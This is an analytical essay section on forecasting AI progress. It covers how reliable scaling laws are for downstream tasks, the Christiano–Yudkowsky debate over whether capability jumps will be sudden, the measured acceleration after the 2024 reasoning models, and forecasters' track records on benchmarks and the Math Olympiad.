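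### How often task scores are predictable

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a simple formula linking loss to task scores fits. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a pattern, had no trend, or jumped.

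The trend also depended on details of the experiment. A second study used some of the same training text and ten of the same tasks, and the trend differed on three of them. Scores on a common-sense test went up and down in one study but improved steadily in the other, which may partly reflect a different number of answer options. Another test seemed to have no trend, but only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. On a reading-comprehension test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training collections looked better.

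The 39% is a success rate for one set of tasks and one kind of formula, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might raise it. Some later work is more encouraging:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if developers keep the number of tokens per weight fixed.
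- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the past scores of publicly available models. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.
- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with tasks on which small models score almost zero. It gives the models varying amounts of help, measures how accuracy depends on both help and model size, and then calculates the score of a larger model without help. A curve fitted only to the unaided scores predicted too high an accuracy.

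These numbers are consistent with the 39%, because an average error can be small even if some tasks follow no simple curve. A two-point error is also easier to achieve on a task where scores barely change than on one where they are about to jump.

Methods for forecasting a larger model's performance are least useful when the architecture is new. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most of them require either a family of models trained at several sizes or a large set of existing models that score well above chance. In 2017, neither existed for transformers on tasks such as answering questions from a prompt.

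One possible shortcut is to forecast the new architecture's loss and assume that models with equal losses have equal abilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) make this assumption, citing evidence that it holds across architectures when the training data are the same. If so, LSTMs and transformers trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on tasks.

The losses have to match closely, however. Sun and Iyyer's modernized 2003 network came fairly close to a transformer in loss but almost always failed on LAMBADA, so a forecaster who ignored the remaining gap would have been badly wrong about that task.

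## Whether researchers expected the jumps, and whether to expect more

Few vision researchers seem to have expected a neural network to win the ImageNet competition in 2012, although neural networks had already won smaller contests. In 2017, the transformer's developers expected it to be useful beyond translation, but they forecast nothing like GPT-3 in their paper. Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued at length about whether more such gains are coming. The language models released since 2024 partly test both views.

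### Expectations before 2012 and 2017

The clearest account of the doubts about neural networks comes from the 2017 reprint of Krizhevsky and colleagues' paper. They recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They say most vision researchers believed people had to design such systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 contest and published this account almost five years later, so they may exaggerate the opposition. But the 2012 entries fit their account, since the strongest rival teams all still used Fisher vectors, even though deep networks had done well in speech recognition and smaller image contests the year before.

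In the 2012 AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. They were right that large networks could improve much further, but waiting would not have been enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms accounted for most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Developers were also sometimes too pessimistic about their own designs. Sutskever and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had been convinced their LSTM translator would fail on long sentences because of its limited memory, but it handled them well.

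Vaswani and colleagues ended their 2017 paper with plans to try the transformer on images, audio and video, to restrict attention so that long inputs would take less computation, and to make generation less sequential. The plan for images worked, though it took three years. Language models still usually generate text one token at a time. The paper did not discuss pretraining a model to predict text, which later made transformers famous.

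### How quickly the field changed its methods

On ImageNet, the switch to deep learning took about a year. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots contest results by method, showing one or two deep-learning attempts in 2012 and almost only deep learning a year later. The post gives no counts, but Russakovsky and colleagues' account of the 2013 entries agrees with it, and almost all teams used convolutional networks in 2014. The post is less reliable on speech recognition, which it says improved after image recognition, because the large fall in speech errors came earlier, in 2011.

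AlexNet's large lead and published code made it easy for image researchers to switch to convolutional networks. Text researchers took longer to switch to transformers, because the first transformer's lead was much smaller. In September 2019, more than two years after the transformer appeared, an LSTM set the Penn Treebank record for models without extra data. BERT probably gave other researchers a stronger reason to switch, because it was easy to reuse.

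### Christiano and Yudkowsky on trends and insights

Christiano worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Both expect AI to transform the world eventually, but they disagree about how abruptly. Christiano expects world output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one, which would give visible warning. Yudkowsky expects much less warning. Even so, Christiano gives an abrupt change a probability of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

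Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a useful technology usually exists before the good version does. When many people are trying to improve something, they find gains quickly and in small steps. Large jumps therefore happen mainly in neglected areas, and become rarer as an area attracts money and people. On this view, scores that many people care about should usually follow their past trend.

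Yudkowsky accepts that almost every invention has precursors, but denies that the precursors must have proportionate effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he gives the example of a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each sets off 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The second reactor is almost identical to the first, but it will explode or melt unless someone stops the reaction.

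Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose intelligence, measured on a hypothetical scale, triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 might earn a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. A graph of the logarithm of its intelligence would be a straight line throughout, but only someone who already knew the right scale and the important threshold could use it to predict the transformation.

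Christiano calls AlexNet a prototype, an innovation that changed people's views quickly but needed years of work to become important in practice. He considers it a larger win than the transformer and expects later ones to be smaller still. No team had entered a large convolutional network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, which supports his point about neglect.

They also support Yudkowsky's point about precursors, since Cireşan's networks had most of AlexNet's parts but didn't visibly affect ImageNet scores. Yudkowsky thinks it was a big insight to learn how to train deep networks without vanishing or exploding gradients. Christiano replies that it was an accumulation of smaller insights, including ReLU, residual connections and batch normalization, mostly from different groups. Yudkowsky concedes that this history doesn't strongly favour either view.

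Yudkowsky cites transformers as the key to text prediction. Christiano describes their invention as removing the LSTM from an LSTM with attention. This fits the translation results, where adding attention raised scores more than removing recurrence later did.

Christiano also proposed a numerical test. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute, and that such wins would get harder to find. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed this test in 2017. Christiano found a gain of about 100-fold for English-to-German translation and 10-fold for English-to-French in the original paper, and accepted this as evidence against his view.

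The 100-fold figure is hard to defend. The base transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train for English to German and scored higher than each of these systems:

| Earlier system | Training compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Multiple of the transformer's |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 9.6 | 2.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 20 | 6.1 |
| Google's recurrent system | 23 | 7.0 |
| ConvS2S, several averaged | 77 | 23 |
| Google's recurrent system, several averaged | 180 | 55 |

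The larger multiples come from comparisons with averaged networks. Averaging may waste compute, since training one larger network might have helped more. The most accurate single network, the mixture of experts, would have needed still more compute to match the transformer's score, so the gain over it was at least sixfold. Ho and colleagues estimate a similar gain, 7.2-fold, for text prediction. The transformer therefore probably passed Christiano's test, though by much less than he first thought.

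Another participant in the debate argued that GPT-3 would not have existed without transformers, because LSTMs improved little when grown past 100 million weights. Christiano answered that nobody can observe what other researchers would have done instead, and that attention was already popular in LSTMs by 2017. Newer recurrent networks such as xLSTM show that large recurrent language models are possible. But xLSTM appeared in 2024 and uses keys and values, an idea taken from transformers, so large language models might have taken years longer to develop without transformers.

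Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued most about the board game Go. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016, added few new ideas to existing technology but broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano estimated the size of the break using Elo ratings, a scale on which a given difference in rating always corresponds to the same odds of winning.

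1. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year.
2. DeepMind's strongest successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress.
3. About five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead of the trend.

Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and noted that games programs play against themselves exaggerate rating differences. His best guess after discussion was about ten years, which would just meet the threshold AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. AlexNet did not meet that threshold.

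Christiano had first measured progress in Go in *stones*, the head start a weaker player receives. Yudkowsky thought Elo was the more obvious choice, and suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made Go look predictable in hindsight. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He said the jump happened because little money and effort had gone into Go programs until DeepMind put a large team on the problem.

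This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Someone has to decide in advance which problems are neglected, and a problem may look well studied until a new method succeeds and people see how little had been tried. For example, ImageNet was the main image-recognition contest in 2012 and had strong teams, but nearly all of them had been improving the same approach.

GPT-3 had ten times as many weights as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months before. Participants in a related discussion disagreed about whether this counts as a discontinuity. One argued that GPT-3 merely followed a known scaling law, so any break was in investment rather than technology. Another replied that a model can be on trend in perplexity and still be ahead of trend in common sense or writing code. Yudkowsky similarly expects scores on popular benchmarks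 to stay on trend because developers work to raise them, while the scores become less related to what people care about.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble turning their disagreement into bets. Yudkowsky worried that they would both extrapolate the same straight lines over short periods, and so make the same predictions. Christiano found this frustrating, because Yudkowsky kept claiming that events had surprised people with Christiano's views. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, suggested taking a set of performance measures and betting on how many would jump above their trends within two or three years. The two men didn't agree on terms, but something close to her test took place in 2024.

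### The reasoning models of 2024

A *reasoning model* writes out many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that lead to a correct result. OpenAI released the first two widely known reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Both are still language models that write one token at a time, so they test the claims about new ideas in general rather than those about architectures.

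Epoch AI measures progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. A related index that Epoch AI built for mathematics uses this formula:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function. If a is 1, a model is right 50% of the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

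Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises by about 90% on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% or 90% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the extra line.

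Two connected lines can show a change of slope but not a jump. Suppose a score starts at 100, rises five points a year for two years, jumps five points, and then rises ten points a year. After t years, the score is 100 + 5t before the jump and 95 + 10t after it. These lines meet at t = 1, a year before the jump. If the lines have to connect, the best fit may therefore put the bend too early and hide the jump. This could explain why the estimated bend comes five months before the first reasoning models.

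Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to earlier results and checked its predictions for the next six months. On the Capabilities Index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon, the best description was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. METR's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence for a sudden break is not conclusive.

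On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

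#### How large the jump was

AI Impacts' method can be applied to the index. The best score before o1-mini was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, and o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later, according to Epoch AI. The result depends on the earlier rate of progress:

| Earlier rate | Points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 0.9 |
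| All leading models before April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

The jump therefore equaled about half a year to two years of progress, similar to the first transformers' lead on text-prediction benchmarks and smaller than AlexNet's lead on ImageNet. Its exact size is uncertain because the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0. OpenAI's full o1 model reached 142.7 in December, so the rise over the whole autumn was larger.

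The earlier rate varies so much because progress nearly stopped after GPT-4. In the longer series, the best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months it rose by only 1.5 points. The rate after April 2024 is only slightly higher than before GPT-4. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore be a return to an earlier pace after a slow year, though the scores from 2021 and 2022 have very wide intervals.

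Models without reasoning also began improving faster at about the same time. Their best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. Reasoning therefore can't be the only cause, unless these models benefited from it indirectly, for example by learning from text that reasoning models had written. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months, as developers used more reinforcement learning and models used more computation while answering. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each answer, which would not count as an insight in Christiano's sense.

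Other developers caught up quickly, as they had after AlexNet. The Chinese company DeepSeek passed o1-mini's score with its R1 model in January 2025, and Google passed o1's with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

#### The pace since then

The best score has risen steadily since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI describes the rise as a straight line of 14 points a year from September 2024. GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The table compares this score with three simple extrapolations to mid-September 2026.

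| Starting point | Assumed rate (points a year) | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, score of 130 | 3.0, the rate since GPT-4 | 137 | 166 |
| June 2024, score of 130 | 8.3, the longer-run rate | 149 | 166 |
| August 2025, score of 150 | 14.8, the rate since o1-mini | 166 | 166 |

The last forecast covers 13 months and is almost exactly right, as Christiano's view would suggest. The other two cover 27 months and miss by 17 and 29 points because the trend changed soon after they start, as Yudkowsky expects to happen occasionally. Straight-line forecasts can therefore be very accurate while a trend holds but far off if it changes, and nothing in the index before September 2024 showed when this trend would change.

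However, nobody could have made the first two forecasts on this scale in June 2024, because GPT-5, which helps to define it, did not exist yet. Yudkowsky's complaint about measures chosen in hindsight therefore partly applies. *General capability* makes a related objection by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the assumptions of the model behind the scale, so a bend in the index could partly reflect those assumptions or the choice of benchmarks. But growth in METR's time horizon, which uses a different scale, also seems to have sped up, by about 40% in October 2024, so the scale probably doesn't fully explain the bend.

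The evidence is mixed on Christiano's prediction that jumps shrink as a field grows. AI attracted far more money in 2024 than in 2017, yet the jump from reasoning was about as large as the one from transformers, measured in years of progress. But his prediction was mainly about small groups beating much larger efforts, and OpenAI was one of the biggest spenders in the field. Yudkowsky had said that AI with human-level generality would need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four, beyond the methods of 2021. Reasoning may be one of these, but he had not described it in advance, so it is only weak evidence for his view.

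### Forecasters' records

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by the end of 2025. Christiano first said less than 4%, then later raised his figure to 8%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

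Other forecasters had also thought this unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 that included a similar question.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky's probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | 1 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 1.9 |
| Christiano, later figure | 8% | 2 |
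| Christiano, first figure | below 4% | 4 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 7 |

*Superforecasters* are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. The last column shows how strongly this one result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over each of the others. A factor of two to four is modest evidence, and even Yudkowsky thought the event would probably not happen.

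Christiano had worked out in advance how such bets would add up. Suppose he gives 4% to each of eight surprising events and Yudkowsky gives 12%. If none happens, the evidence favours Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or 2.0. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6. A set of eight with one success would therefore roughly cancel a set with none. Judging either man's method would require a list of similar predictions, including the surprises that did not occur, and they never completed one.

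The gold medal also had a precursor of the kind Christiano expects. In July 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points at the Olympiad, one short of gold. They needed people to translate the problems into a formal language, and took up to three days to solve some of them. The 2025 models scored seven points more using a different method. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit.

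Forecasters had underestimated progress in mathematics before. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores models would reach on several benchmarks by June 2022. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the median forecast was 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the actual score, set by Chinchilla, was 67.5%.

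Google beat the forecasts on MATH without a new architecture. It trained its existing PaLM transformer further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its working, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Each step was a fairly modest idea, much as Christiano would predict, but the combined score was about four times what forecasters expected.

Other forecasts were too optimistic. In Steinhardt's contest, progress in recognizing images altered slightly to fool a network was slower than the median forecast. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs had not brought an equally large gain on these images.
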